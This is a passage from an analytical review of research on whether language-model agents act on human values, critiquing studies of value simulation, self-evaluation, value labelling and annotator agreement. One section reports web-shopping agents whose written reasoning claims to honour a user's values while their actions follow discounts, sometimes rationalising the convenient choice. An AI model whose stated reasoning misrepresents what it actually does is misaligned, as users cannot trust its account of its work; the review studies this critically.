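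The spread also did not fall steadily for every value. For benevolence, it was 5 per cent after two rounds, 38 per cent after four and 1 per cent after eight. The researchers give no margins of error, so some of this movement may be due to chance.

The evidence for polarisation is weaker than the evidence for loss of variety. The average shift towards the extremes grew from 0.01 with no rounds to 0.09 with eight, on a 2-point-wide scale. Conformity moved furthest, by 0.17, while tradition became slightly less extreme than in real people. These shifts could still matter if real people's scores lie close together, but checking this would require the spread of those scores in the same units.

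For most values, the simulated users clustered together, a little further from neutral than real users. Zhang and colleagues describe the model's positions as increasingly binary, but that doesn't fit the loss of variety, because a population split between −1 and 1 would have a very large spread.

Self-evaluation had mixed effects on prediction accuracy. With two rounds, accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.43 for Yelp star ratings, but fell from 0.38 to 0.31 for the sentiment of Reddit comments and from 0.04 to 0.02 for the type of place people went next. Two more rounds changed almost nothing. The Yelp result resembles the gym example because the agents predicted individual ratings better while the population as a whole became less varied.

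### Selection without reasoning

Picking the best of many candidates could produce both failures even if the model's reasoning about values were sound. The following illustrative calculation doesn't come from Zhang and colleagues. Suppose that how strongly candidate actions express some value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the agent always keeps the candidate that expresses the value most.

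| Rounds | Candidates | Average of the best | Standard deviation of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 17 | 1.79 | 0.54 |

The average moves towards the extreme because an agent with more candidates is more likely to have an unusual one. The spread narrows because nearly every set of 17 contains an extreme candidate, so the candidates that win are similar.

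The last column is close to the average spreads in the experiment, which were 1.07, 0.76, 0.65, 0.59 and 0.51 times the human spread. The match may be a coincidence, because it disappears if the published figures are variances, and no single value follows the pattern closely. The calculation also assumes that everyone draws from the same curve and that the scorer gives higher scores to more of the value for all of them. If it gives higher scores to more tradition for traditional users and to less tradition for the others, selection pushes the two groups apart and can widen the spread. That might explain why the conservation values stayed too varied, while benevolence, which a language model may score highly for everybody, lost much of its spread.

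The same pressure applies whoever does the scoring, including a verifier trained on human behaviour. The trained generator's population had 128 per cent of the human spread without the verifier and 101 per cent in the full architecture. So the verifier seems to have narrowed the population too, and the result was close to human partly because the generator's population was too varied to begin with. Zhang and colleagues report only the average for their own architecture, which could hide errors in opposite directions, as the prompted agents' 107 per cent did.

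The dispute is therefore about what the score measures. If it measures how well an evening serves the worker's independence, two hours at the gym can score higher than 20 minutes, and a more extreme evening can always score higher still. If it measures how closely an evening resembles what people like her did, an ordinary evening scores higher than an extreme one. This removes the push towards extremes, but an agent that always picks the top-scoring evening would still give her the same typical one every time. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring evenings more likely, would restore some variety.

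A simple control would separate the effects of reasoning from those of selection. The agent could generate 17 candidates and choose one at random, or reason at length about a single candidate. Without such a comparison, the experiment is evidence against repeated selection by the model's own score, but it provides little evidence about reasoning in general.

### Reasoning before a reply

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, without scoring a series of candidates, so the argument about selection doesn't directly apply to them. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested something closer to this kind of reasoning in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. They collected 4,941 requests for advice written by GPT-4o. It had reworded 1,194 situations from earlier collections so that each version stressed a different concern without naming any value.

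For each request, models stated whether advice in that situation should encourage each of Schwartz's ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. They also replied to the user twice, once immediately and once after writing out four steps of reasoning. Two OpenAI models then labeled which values each reply encouraged and which it discouraged. On 240 examples, these labels agreed fairly well with people's (0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

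The main score measures how well the values in a reply match the ones the model had stated, where 1 is a perfect match. The table covers 500 of the requests.

| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |

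Reasoning lowered the match for three models and raised it for Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four. Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large, though Gemini's is the least certain. Gemini's result is a good reason not to treat GPT-4o's behaviour as typical of newer models, but one exception doesn't establish that newer models avoid the problem.

The loss from reasoning was also small. Rakshit and colleagues give a second measure, the distance between stated and expressed values. Going from neutral to encouraging counts as one step, and the maximum across ten values is 20 steps. Over the full set of requests, GPT-4o's immediate replies averaged 3.37 steps from its stated values and its reasoned replies averaged 3.57, so reasoning added about one step in every five requests. More importantly, both kinds of reply matched the stated values only loosely.

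Part of that looseness may come from the main score, which gives the three labels equal weight however rare they are. Suppose a model says that advice should encourage benevolence in 95 requests out of 100, stay neutral in four and discourage it in one, and then encourages it in all 100 replies. Its replies match its stated judgments 95 per cent of the time, but it scores only about 0.32 because it scores zero on the two rare labels. The scoring rule alone could produce the pattern that Rakshit and colleagues report, in which benevolence and self-direction, which GPT-4o endorsed often, scored close to chance, while values with a more even mix of labels did better.

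A more basic problem is that the score uses the model's own statement as the reference. If the worker asks about her evening, a model might state that advice should encourage achievement, then notice while reasoning that she hasn't slept, and leave achievement out. Its score would fall even though its advice had improved. The score measures whether the model is consistent with its own statement, and meets neither the descriptive nor the normative standard.

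The same question arises when a value appears in the reasoning but not in the reply, which Rakshit and colleagues call suppression. GPT-4o often dropped stimulation, power and achievement, and more often kept security and universalism. The researchers suggest that training for safe and socially acceptable answers may be responsible. But a good adviser also considers some values and sets them aside. Telling bias from good judgement would require checking whether GPT-4o dropped these values mainly in situations where they didn't matter, but the published rates combine all situations.

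The researchers also tried to repair the mismatch with an auditing program that compared the values in a draft with the stated ones, planned corrections and had a model rewrite the text. When the program rewrote GPT-4o's immediate replies, the match rose from 0.451 to 0.539 after one rewrite and 0.577 after two. When it corrected only the reasoning and let the model write a new reply, the match rose only from 0.432 to 0.444 after two attempts.

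The program accepted a rewritten reply only if the score stayed the same or improved, so the method also involves repeated selection. This helped because the score rewarded closeness to a target profile and counted overdoing a value as an error. The same labelling method guided the rewriting and graded the result, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. In a blind comparison, however, people who expressed a preference chose the version with two rewrites over the original 65 per cent of the time, so the gain isn't only due to the grading method.

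### Stated values and choices

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave models and people the same test. They took 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice and had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 write an action to fit each of Schwartz's ten values. This produced 15,000 questions whose four options each served a different value. Ten models answered them, five from American companies and five from Chinese companies. So did 47 people in the United States, who each answered just over 100. Both groups also completed Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire.

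The order of values in the questionnaire only weakly matched the order in the choices, with a correlation of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Huang and colleagues conclude that both have a gap between knowing and acting, but each correlation rests on only ten points, one per value. The human figure is therefore compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. Ten points are too few to establish that the gap is large, or that it differs between models and people.

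Some of the gap may also come from the options. In one post, a mother objects to her former partner introducing their three-year-old son to his new girlfriend at a bouncy castle party. The options are to insist on being consulted in future, to propose a meeting about their agreement, to focus on the boy's enjoyment, or to remind the father of family traditions. Someone who cares deeply about tradition might still propose the meeting because it is the most sensible advice.

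If some options are plainly better than others, sensible people and models will choose them whatever their values. The models did converge, with every pair correlating at 0.99 or higher in the values they chose, including pairs with Grok-4, which always reasons before answering. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of the difference between people and models is noise, because each person answered far fewer questions than a model, and people gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time when a question was repeated. But noise can hardly explain strongly opposed priorities. The models' convergence is a different kind of loss of variety, because it appears without personas or rounds of self-evaluation.

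A second experiment comes closer to testing whether models recognise a value but fail to act on it. Huang and colleagues told four models to pick the option that best reflected a named value, and the models did so 88.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell when the same models were told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, losing 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for the value of achievement.

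Huang and colleagues call this drop role-play resistance. Schwartz's distinction between importance and relevance suggests a more favorable reading. A person who prizes achievement doesn't choose the ambitious option in every situation, especially in disputes about childcare. A model that answers as that person would should sometimes choose another option, but the test counts that as an error. The drop could therefore reflect either a failure to act on a value or correct judgment about when the value applies.

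### Naming a value and taking the discount

The gap is easier to see when an agent has a task to finish. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built copies of six kinds of website, including a shop, a restaurant guide and a flight-booking service. They gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying headphones or picking a coffee shop, for a user called Sarah. Some instructions named one of her values (such as tradition or frugality), some named a concrete preference (such as vegan food), and some named neither. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and 427 runs finished.

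Naming a value changed what the agents bought. They chose organic products for universalism and favoured family businesses for tradition. But their actions sometimes did not match their reasoning. An agent shopping for someone who valued tradition wrote that it would look for family-owned or long-established cafés, but then searched for "coffee shop", filtered for more than four stars and took the first result. Other agents wrote about the environment but bought the item with the larger discount.

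In some runs, the reasoning justified a convenient choice, as when one agent described organic milk as innovative. When buying headphones for a frugal user, agents consistently took the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less. Promotions also seemed to shorten searches. When GPT-4o had a value to follow, it took an average of 5.9 steps in tasks without promotions and 2.6 in tasks with them. Only six of the 14 tasks had promotions, so some of this difference may come from the tasks themselves, although it remained when the researchers controlled for the type of task.

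These results also include the best evidence for deliberation. Runs in which the action matched the stated value took 1.8 more steps on average than runs in which it didn't. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe this as a medium-to-large effect that explains 13 per cent of the variation in the number of steps, but the test result they report (F = 6.53, with 2 and 424 degrees of freedom) implies only about 3 per cent. The association is real but weak, and it doesn't show that the extra steps caused the better match. Some tasks may both take more steps and make a value easier to follow.

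Unlike extra rounds of self-evaluation, extra steps on a website can give an agent new information. For example, it may open another listing and learn that a café has belonged to one family since 1950.

### A good evaluation that doesn't reach the action

A model may also have the information it needs and not use it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for this inside three open models in *Represented but Not Used*. They use "value" to mean the usefulness of an action, measured by how much reward an agent can expect after taking it, not something like security or achievement, so their findings apply to human values only by analogy.

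The models played two games, crossing a small grid with hidden obstacles and shopping on a simulated website for a product that fitted a description. In the grid game, the researchers worked out which available action was better using the shortest path on the part of the grid the agent had seen. In the shopping game, they used the average reward over 40 simulated continuations of the trip. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the better action from the numbers inside the network.

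In the grid, the probe was right while the model chose wrongly in 34 to 58 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. The model was right and the probe wrong in less than 2 per cent. On the shopping site, only the probe was right in 40 to 44 per cent of decisions, and only the model in 8 to 13 per cent. The network often contained the information needed for a better choice, but the model's choice didn't reflect it. However, the probe was trained on the correct answers, so its success doesn't show that the model itself preferred the better action.

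Luo and colleagues therefore altered the networks' internal numbers to see whether the choices would change. Shifting the numbers in the direction the probe relied on had little consistent effect. Shifting them in a direction learned from how they differ between better and worse prospects was more effective. With this adjustment, the smallest model's success rate in the grid rose from 14 to 30 per cent, and the largest model's average reward on the shopping site rose from 0.36 to 0.45. In the grid, a separate rule replaced moves into known obstacles with the best legal move, which may account for some of the gain.

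By analogy, GPT-4o might represent the worker's exhaustion accurately and still send her to the gym, in which case telling it more about her day wouldn't help. Researchers can calculate the shortest path through the grid, but to run the same test on human values, they would first need people to judge which evening was best for her. The probe's reliability would be limited by the quality of those judgements.

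### Human inconsistency and the assistant's task

Defenders of self-evaluation can reply that it would be odd to reject a model for being inconsistent, since people are inconsistent too. *Knowing But Not Doing* found that the correlation between professed values and choices was only slightly higher for people than for models, and research on people has long found that values predict behaviour imperfectly.

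This reply only partly works for simulations. A simulated office worker should sometimes fall short of her values, but in the ways that real office workers do. An agent and a person can show correlations of similar size, and so be about equally inconsistent, but have quite different lapses. A person might skip the gym because she is tired, whereas a shopping agent drops tradition because it sees a discount badge.

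Human inconsistency is a weak excuse for inconsistency in an assistant. Someone who keeps ordering late meals and regretting them may want an assistant because it doesn't have that habit.

The defenders' stronger reply is that Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents reproduce a population, which an assistant doesn't need to do. The most dramatic result in the experiment was the loss of variety in benevolence. A simulated town where everyone is equally benevolent is a poor model of a real one, but there is nothing wrong with a company's assistant treating every user with the same benevolence, and it could even be desirable.

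This doesn't rule out problems with self-evaluation in assistants that personalise their advice. Such an assistant has to judge how much each value matters to a particular user on a particular occasion, and it serves her badly if it treats her strong preference for independence as a rule. The experiment didn't test whether someone like the tired worker would have welcomed GPT-4o's advice to go to the gym, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o made this mistake with her.

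## Can past behaviour show which values were active?

Zhang and colleagues claim that their verifier makes good predictions and also explicitly models value activation, so a developer could look inside it and see which values were behind a choice. This relies on the inference that, because people act on the values that are active at the time and records capture those acts, a model that predicts the acts has learned the activations.

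Suppose the tired office worker goes to the gym one Tuesday after work and checks in on Foursquare. She may want to beat her personal best (achievement), join colleagues who go on Tuesdays and expect her there (conformity), or enjoy the sauna (hedonism). Or she may have gone every Tuesday for two years and no longer think about it.

### One gym visit, four explanations

Habit is a problem for the claim that people act on active values. The worker may have joined the gym because she valued achievement, but achievement may have no bearing on tonight's visit. The verifier can't represent this possibility because its weights on the ten values always add up to 1, so it would attribute even a purely habitual visit to those values.

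The record of the visit also contains only a type of place and a length of stay. It omits the invitation she turned down, the message from her colleagues, and whether she exercised or sat in the café. People also choose when to check in, and some may be keener to announce a gym visit than a late-night burger. Reviews and comments reveal more about people's reasons, but people write them for an audience.

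The last step is the weakest. On an ordinary Tuesday, all four explanations lead to the same prediction, and a model could make it from the day of the week alone. Accurate prediction shows that the context and the person's history contain information about what she will do, but not that any number inside the model stands for achievement or hedonism.

Data from many people helps a little. If people with high achievement scores go to the gym more often than others with similar diaries, achievement probably plays a part. But that pattern describes value traits across a population, and doesn't show what motivated this worker on this Tuesday. The inference also assumes that going to the gym means much the same to everyone.

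### The same act can serve a value or harm it

In Schwartz's theory, an act expresses a value because it serves the goal behind it. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, argue that whether an act expresses a value depends on whether the person believes it serves that goal. Someone who cares about nature will favour electric cars if she thinks they are cleaner than the alternatives, and oppose them if she thinks they are worse. People pick up many of these beliefs from the society around them. Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite research in which saving water was a typical expression of environmentalism in Brazil but not in the United Kingdom, and the reverse was true of choosing cleaner transport.

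They tested the idea on 1,724 people, mostly in the United States, who filled in a values questionnaire and then read about three choices. One was whether to share a ride with a stranger. Some participants read that reviewers called the driver extremely careful. Others read that he kept stopping for energy drinks and seemed to have been partying, and a third group read nothing specific about his driving. The other two choices, about hiring an immigrant and taking a training course, also came in three versions.

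The table shows how much participants' attitude to each choice, on a seven-point scale, changed with each extra point of the relevant value.

| Choice and value | Described as serving the value | Neutral description | Described as harming the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring the applicant (universalism) | +0.46 | +0.30 | −0.32 |
| Sharing the ride (security) | +0.22 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| Taking the course (conformity) | +0.16 | +0.16 | −0.08 |

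The description reversed the direction of the link in all three cases. The neutral column shows that people also bring their own beliefs. Those who valued security disliked the ride even when they read nothing about how the man drove, presumably because they already thought riding with strangers was dangerous.

The experiment is limited because it measured attitudes and intentions, not actions, and because its versions differed in more than wording. In one version the applicant had suffered discrimination, and in another he faced accusations of sexual harassment, which are a good reason not to hire him whatever one's values. Ponizovskiy and colleagues reply that people in real life also form views of the same thing from different information.

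If the record shows only that someone took the ride, a verifier can't tell whether security counted for or against it without knowing what the person believed about the driver. Similarly, one colleague may associate the gym with discipline and another with vanity. A verifier might learn such beliefs from a long history of comments, but is unlikely to find them in a list of check-ins.

### Value and behaviour in simulated populations

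Language models have learned many of these shared associations from text. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tested how well the associations match those in real people. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values, for example, power or tradition, and gave them a values questionnaire and five measures of behaviour or personality. They combined the answers into simulated populations and calculated how strongly each value correlated with each behaviour. They then compared these correlations with the corresponding ones from studies of people by correlating the two sets, so a result of 1 would mean an identical pattern.

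Averaged over the models, the match ranged from 0.39 for a questionnaire about helping and sharing to 0.78 for a game in which players either keep some money or give it to a partner, which triggers an equal donation to charity. For a list of 85 everyday behaviours, it was 0.73. The models have evidently learned much of what people with different values tend to do, or at least say they do.

These scores call for some caution. The human figures for the charity game come from only 46 students, so the benchmark for the best match is shaky. The score also compares the pattern of links but ignores their strength, so a simulated population would still match perfectly if every link were twice as strong as it is among people. This matters because a model told that it "greatly values" power could well exaggerate. Most of the measures are questionnaires, and the one on everyday behaviour groups its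 items by the value psychologists expect each to express.

The results of Yehudai and colleagues suggest that a model can link an act to the value it usually reflects, such as hard training to ambition. The researchers don't claim to recover anyone's motives. Using this association to interpret a single gym visit would be guessing from a stereotype, and the guess would be wrong for anyone who went only to use the sauna.

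### Reading values from what people write

Zhang and colleagues trained their verifier on value profiles from an automatic tool called Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), which Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*. GPV is based on the premise that people notice and describe the world selectively, according to what they care about. For example, if people hear about plans for a park, someone who values pleasure will mention the picnics, while someone who values economy will mention the cost.

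GPV works as follows:

1. A program cuts the text into segments, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrites each as short self-contained statements that reveal a value, such as "I was proud that my boss praised my work."
2. A second model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, estimates whether each statement is relevant to each value.
3. For relevant values, it estimates the probability that the statement supports the value and the probability that it opposes it. The score is the first minus the second.
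4. The program averages a person's scores for each value, leaving out statements that are irrelevant or neutral.

In an invented example, the statement about the boss might have a 0.90 probability of supporting achievement and a 0.05 probability of opposing it. Its score is the difference, 0.85. If a later statement about hating competition scores −0.45, the writer's achievement score is the average of the two scores, 0.20.

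If the premise is that people notice what they care about, how often they bring up achievement should be informative, but averaging discards this frequency. A blogger who mentions success once, with a score of 0.9, ranks above one who writes about it daily with scores of 0.8.

Ye and colleagues tested the second model on 200 questionnaire items covering 50 values it hadn't been trained on. It correctly identified whether an item supported or opposed its value 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. Since 146 of the items supported their value, always answering "supports" would have scored 73 per cent.

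They then applied the whole procedure to 791 blogs. Of 48,888 readings, 86.6 per cent agreed with the author's overall score for the same value. Ye and colleagues interpret this as stability, but some agreement is guaranteed because each reading is part of the overall score. And if nearly everyone writes favourably about benevolence, a reading for benevolence will usually agree with any author's overall score. The test also counts a shift between contexts as an inconsistency. It can support GPV as a measure of someone's general profile, but it is not evidence that GPV detects which values are active at a given moment.

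The blog scores roughly reproduced the arrangement of Schwartz's circle, though the conservation values lay further from the rest than the theory predicts. Men's and women's scores also differed in the directions earlier research suggested.

GPV compared less well with the personal values dictionary, an established method that counts words associated with each value. For the four broad groups of values on Schwartz's circle, the two methods' scores for the same group correlated at between 0.04 and 0.09. With 791 authors, a correlation has to reach about 0.07 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the one for self-enhancement did. GPV's openness score correlated slightly more strongly with the dictionary's self-enhancement score (0.054) than with its openness score (0.037).

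Ye and colleagues blame the low agreement on the dictionary, with some justification. In their example, a pupil is delighted by a teacher's praise but uses none of the dictionary's words for achievement, and then picks up some "money", which the dictionary counts towards power. Counting words is crude, so low agreement doesn't prove GPV wrong, but it doesn't support GPV either. The validation also doesn't compare GPV's scores with the bloggers' own answers to a questionnaire. These results don't justify Zhang and colleagues' description of GPV as extensively tested on people and accurate.

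CVABench also uses GPV on material it was not designed for. GPV can draw on the reasons bloggers give for what they do, but most records in CVABench are check-ins, such as "gym, one hour", which give no reasons.

### One instrument for the profiles and the results

Zhang and colleagues use GPV both to create the agents' value profiles and to measure the values that the simulated population later expresses. An error in GPV could therefore affect both sets of scores and go unnoticed when they are compared. Suppose GPV scores every mention of the gym as achievement, although most people who mention it go because their friends do. The agents learn that people with high achievement scores go to the gym. GPV then scores the simulated gym visits as achievement too, so the simulated population matches the real one even though both scores are wrong.

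Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GPV may be biased, but argue that because the training signal ultimately comes from real behaviour, the bias can't build up as it does when a language model judges its own kind of output. The verifier only has to find whatever correlation exists between the measured values and what people did.

This is a good answer about prediction. A star rating can be checked without GPV, and useless profiles would not have helped the agent get more ratings right. But it doesn't show that the values are named correctly. If someone swapped the labels "achievement" and "conformity" in every profile, the verifier would report the wrong value each time, but checking against real behaviour wouldn't reveal the mistake because the numbers would predict it exactly as well as before.

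Another leak is possible. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether a test user's profile excludes the record that the agent has to predict. If GPV read that review, the profile would contain some information about the answer.

### Attention weights as evidence of activation

The case that the verifier represents activation depends mainly on its attention weights, the proportions in which it blends the ten values in a given context. If the weights track activation, they should change with the situation. Zhang and colleagues averaged them for each of three Reddit communities: one where people invite others to change their minds, one for unpopular opinions, and one for simple explanations of difficult subjects. The weights were similar in all three, higher for hedonism and security and lower for benevolence.

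They conclude that the community is too coarse a unit, and turn to single words. That may be right, since each community hosts many kinds of conversation and an average can hide the differences. But a verifier that gives the values nearly fixed weights in every context would also produce similar averages across communities. Defending an opinion and explaining how magnets work are different enough that some difference should have remained after averaging.

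To analyse words, they calculated the average weight each value received in contexts containing a given word, counting a context more when the word was distinctive of it. They then rescaled each word's weights so that the highest became 1 and the lowest 0, and sorted the words by which value ranked highest. They read the clear diagonal in the resulting chart as confirmation that different words activate different values, but this sorting would produce a diagonal from any set of weights. The rescaling also hides how large the differences are, because a word whose weights run from 0.099 to 0.101 gets the same range as one whose weights run from 0.02 to 0.50.

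Separate word clouds avoid the rescaling, but some of their words are odd. "Creativity" is prominent for achievement, although it belongs to self-direction in Schwartz's theory.

Even weights that varied sensibly might not explain the verifier's choices. Language model researchers have argued about this since 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that text classifiers could often reach almost the same answer with very different attention weights, and that the weights often disagreed with other measures of which words mattered. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each example, so there might be no trained model that produces them. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

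The verifier computes one blend of values for each context and uses it to score every candidate, so a value can have a large weight without affecting the choice. Hedonism might make up half of the blend but raise the scores for the gym, the bar and going to bed by the same amount. A value with a weight of 0.1 could then decide the choice. To find out whether hedonism had an effect, a developer would have to remove it from the blend and check whether the verifier picks a different activity. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

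### How close the learned values come to a circle

Zhang and colleagues' other evidence comes from the embeddings that the verifier learns for the values. If these reflect human psychology, they should fall in the order of Schwartz's circle. The researchers reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and counted how many pairs of values were out of order around the centre. Since a circle has no starting point, they used the rotation with the fewest such pairs. The score is 1 minus the share of pairs out of order, so a perfect match scores 1. The verifier scored 0.48 before training and 0.75 after.

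They left out power and security because the tool's output for them looked unstable. That leaves eight values, which form 28 pairs, so a score of 0.75 means seven pairs were out of order.

Eight values in random order have 14 of their 28 pairs out of order on average, which would score 0.5. Choosing the best of the eight rotations for each order reduces that average to about 7.9 pairs, for a score of 0.72. The trained verifier did better than this second chance level by less than one pair.

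The score of 0.48 before training is puzzling because no arrangement of eight values can produce it. Eight values form 28 pairs, so the nearest possible scores are 0.46 and 0.50. The 0.48 may be an average over several runs, or the program may not have followed the published formula. If the program skipped the search for the best rotation, chance would be 0.5 and the improvement to 0.75 would be more impressive. The formula can also be too harsh, since a perfect circle running in the opposite direction would score only 0.57.

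Zhang and colleagues also report errors in the learned order. Achievement ended up beside self-direction, and hedonism beside tradition, although the theory treats gratification and restraint as opposites. The researchers suggest that data on these opposing values was sparse. Misplacing hedonism matters for the tired worker, because what to do that evening depends on how much weight pleasure gets.

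Even a perfect circle would be limited evidence. It would show that the verifier had learned which values go together across people, which it could pick up from the profiles themselves, but not whether the context makes one value active on a particular evening.

### The diversity score

The architecture's diversity score of +1.06 per cent is the figure that best supports it as a model of populations. A score of 0 would mean that simulated people's values vary exactly as much as real people's. But the score is an average over the ten values, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did for the prompted agents.

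A reasonable-looking diversity score can hide large errors on individual values. An extreme case is a simple role-playing agent that ignores the value scores and had a diversity score of +10.29. Its spread was 251 per cent of the human figure for achievement and 25 per cent for benevolence, and it missed the human spread by an average of 53 percentage points per value. Without value-by-value figures for the full architecture, nobody can tell whether its score of +1.06 hides similar errors.

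The confusion between variances and standard deviations also affects this score. The published formula compares variances, so if the underlying figures are standard deviations, the role-playing agent would have scored +66 under that formula, not +10. The full architecture would have scored at least +2.1, and possibly far more, because squaring the ratios gives extra weight to the values that vary too much.

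A system could get a perfect score and still assign the wrong values to individuals. If the simulated people's value scores were shuffled at random, so that the devout user got the thrill-seeker's scores, the spread would stay the same. Matching the spread also doesn't show that the averages are right, and Zhang and colleagues publish no numbers on how far their own system's averages moved towards the extremes.

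### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

One gym visit can't reveal the worker's reasons, but her response to changes could. Each explanation predicts that a different change would keep her away:

| If she goes because of | She should go less often when |
|---|---|
| Achievement | The gym stops recording members' results |
| Conformity | Her colleagues switch to another evening |
| Hedonism | The sauna closes |
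| Habit | Her office moves and the gym is no longer on her way home |

The separation isn't perfect, since her colleagues may do most of their talking in the sauna. But a record covering several such changes would be far more informative than two years of identical Tuesdays. Foursquare's data contains few of these details, so someone would have to collect them.

A developer can run the same kind of test on the verifier without waiting for a change such as the sauna closing. Paired contexts, which can also test self-evaluation, would work here if the developer decides in advance which value should gain influence and which candidate should benefit. For example, if two contexts differ only in whether the colleagues are going, conformity should have more weight when they are, and the verifier should be more likely to pick the gym. Removing conformity from the blend should eliminate that shift.

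Passing would show that the verifier uses something that behaves like conformity. To show that people do the same, researchers would need reports made in the moment, like the ratings Skimina and colleagues collected. If participants also shared their check-ins and messages, researchers could compare the verifier's weights for each act with the person's own ratings. Asking participants what they expected the act to achieve would reveal the beliefs that Ponizovskiy and colleagues found so influential. People may misjudge their own motives, so the ratings would be an imperfect reference, but researchers could use them to check the value labels without relying on GPV.

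## Whose judgement decides which values are appropriate?

Ratings made in the moment come from the person who acted. Most studies that check value labels instead ask someone else, often a crowdworker, and the question varies between studies. Suppose a friend writes, "Dan at work has been claiming for dinners that never happened. He covered for me for weeks when my mum was ill. Should I report him?" Researchers could ask a human judge at least four questions about this message.

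| Question to the judge | One possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which values does the message express? | Benevolence, since the friend dwells on what Dan did for her |
| Which values does the situation raise? | Benevolence, conformity (the expenses rules), universalism (fairness to honest colleagues) and security (Dan might retaliate) |
| Which values would you act on? | Security: "I'd keep quiet" |
| Which values ought to guide anyone in her position? | Universalism and benevolence: tell Dan to pay the money back, and report him if he refuses |

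One judge can give all four answers without contradicting himself. The message doesn't mention retaliation, so he has no reason to say it expresses security, but he may well think of security when he imagines being in the friend's position. He can also admit that he would keep quiet out of fear and still believe that people should speak up.

The choice of question affects what an agent trained on the answers learns. An assistant that learned what judges would do might advise the friend to say nothing, while one that learned what they think ought to count might suggest talking to Dan first. Only the question about what ought to guide people addresses the normative standard. The question about what a judge would act on is relevant to the descriptive standard only if the agent imitates him or people like him and he predicts his own behaviour correctly. Asking whether a message expresses a value,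 or whether a situation raises it, does not establish how much that value should count.

### Agreement about the values in a text

Early work on labelling values assumed that each text had one right set of labels. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) presents 9,324 arguments from sources such as newspaper editorials, religious texts and online democracy platforms. Three crowdworkers judged each argument for 54 values, and competitors then built programs to reproduce the labels. One argument supports economic sanctions on the grounds that they provide security and ensure that citizens are treated fairly. Its labels are societal security and concern for others. Arguments like this are relatively easy to label because their reasons are explicit.

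People often disagree about how strongly a social media post expresses a given value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly posts from real Twitter feeds expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. Each person rated 30 posts, and a typical post received ratings from six people. The researchers trained participants on posts with an obvious answer and turned away those who then failed a short test. Even so, the ratings two people gave the same post had an average rank correlation of only 0.20.

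The researchers point out that this measure is harsh. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0. If two people each find one faint value in a post, but not the same one, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their correlation is −0.05. The figure is better for comparing one kind of judge with another than for measuring how well people understand posts.

Some of the disagreement is related to people's own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and personal security, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. If so, someone who prizes achievement may see it in a post about a marathon that another reader thinks is about friendship.

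Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, found even less agreement. Five annotators labelled the values in 50 short justifications that residents of a Dutch municipality had written for their choices about energy policy. The annotators used 54 labels, which the researchers merged into 20 categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.014. With so few annotators and texts, the exact figure means little. But the same five people reached 0.51 on the topic of each text, so they evidently understood the texts, and carelessness is unlikely to explain why they agreed so much less about values.

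### Agreement about the values a situation raises

There is less evidence on relevance. The nearest figure comes from *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), in which twelve annotators chose the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in 1,000 short Russian texts about situations. Two annotators labelled each text, and they picked the same value 62.4 per cent of the time, which gives an agreement score of 0.58 after correcting for chance.

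That is far better than the agreement on posts and energy policy, but the task was easier. Two language models had already given each text the same main value, which probably favoured clear cases. When both people agreed, they chose the models' value for 611 of 624 texts. For another 339 texts, only one person chose it, which the researchers take as a sign that some texts allow a second plausible reading.

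Choosing the most prominent value is also different from listing every relevant one. Most judges might agree that loyalty or honesty is the main value in the friend's dilemma without any of them considering whether she could lose her job. The second or third most prominent value may be the one that changes an assistant's advice. Sorensen and colleagues asked people directly whether values were relevant, and Kaleido's scores correlated only weakly with the share who said yes.

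### Why a model can be closer to the consensus than a person is

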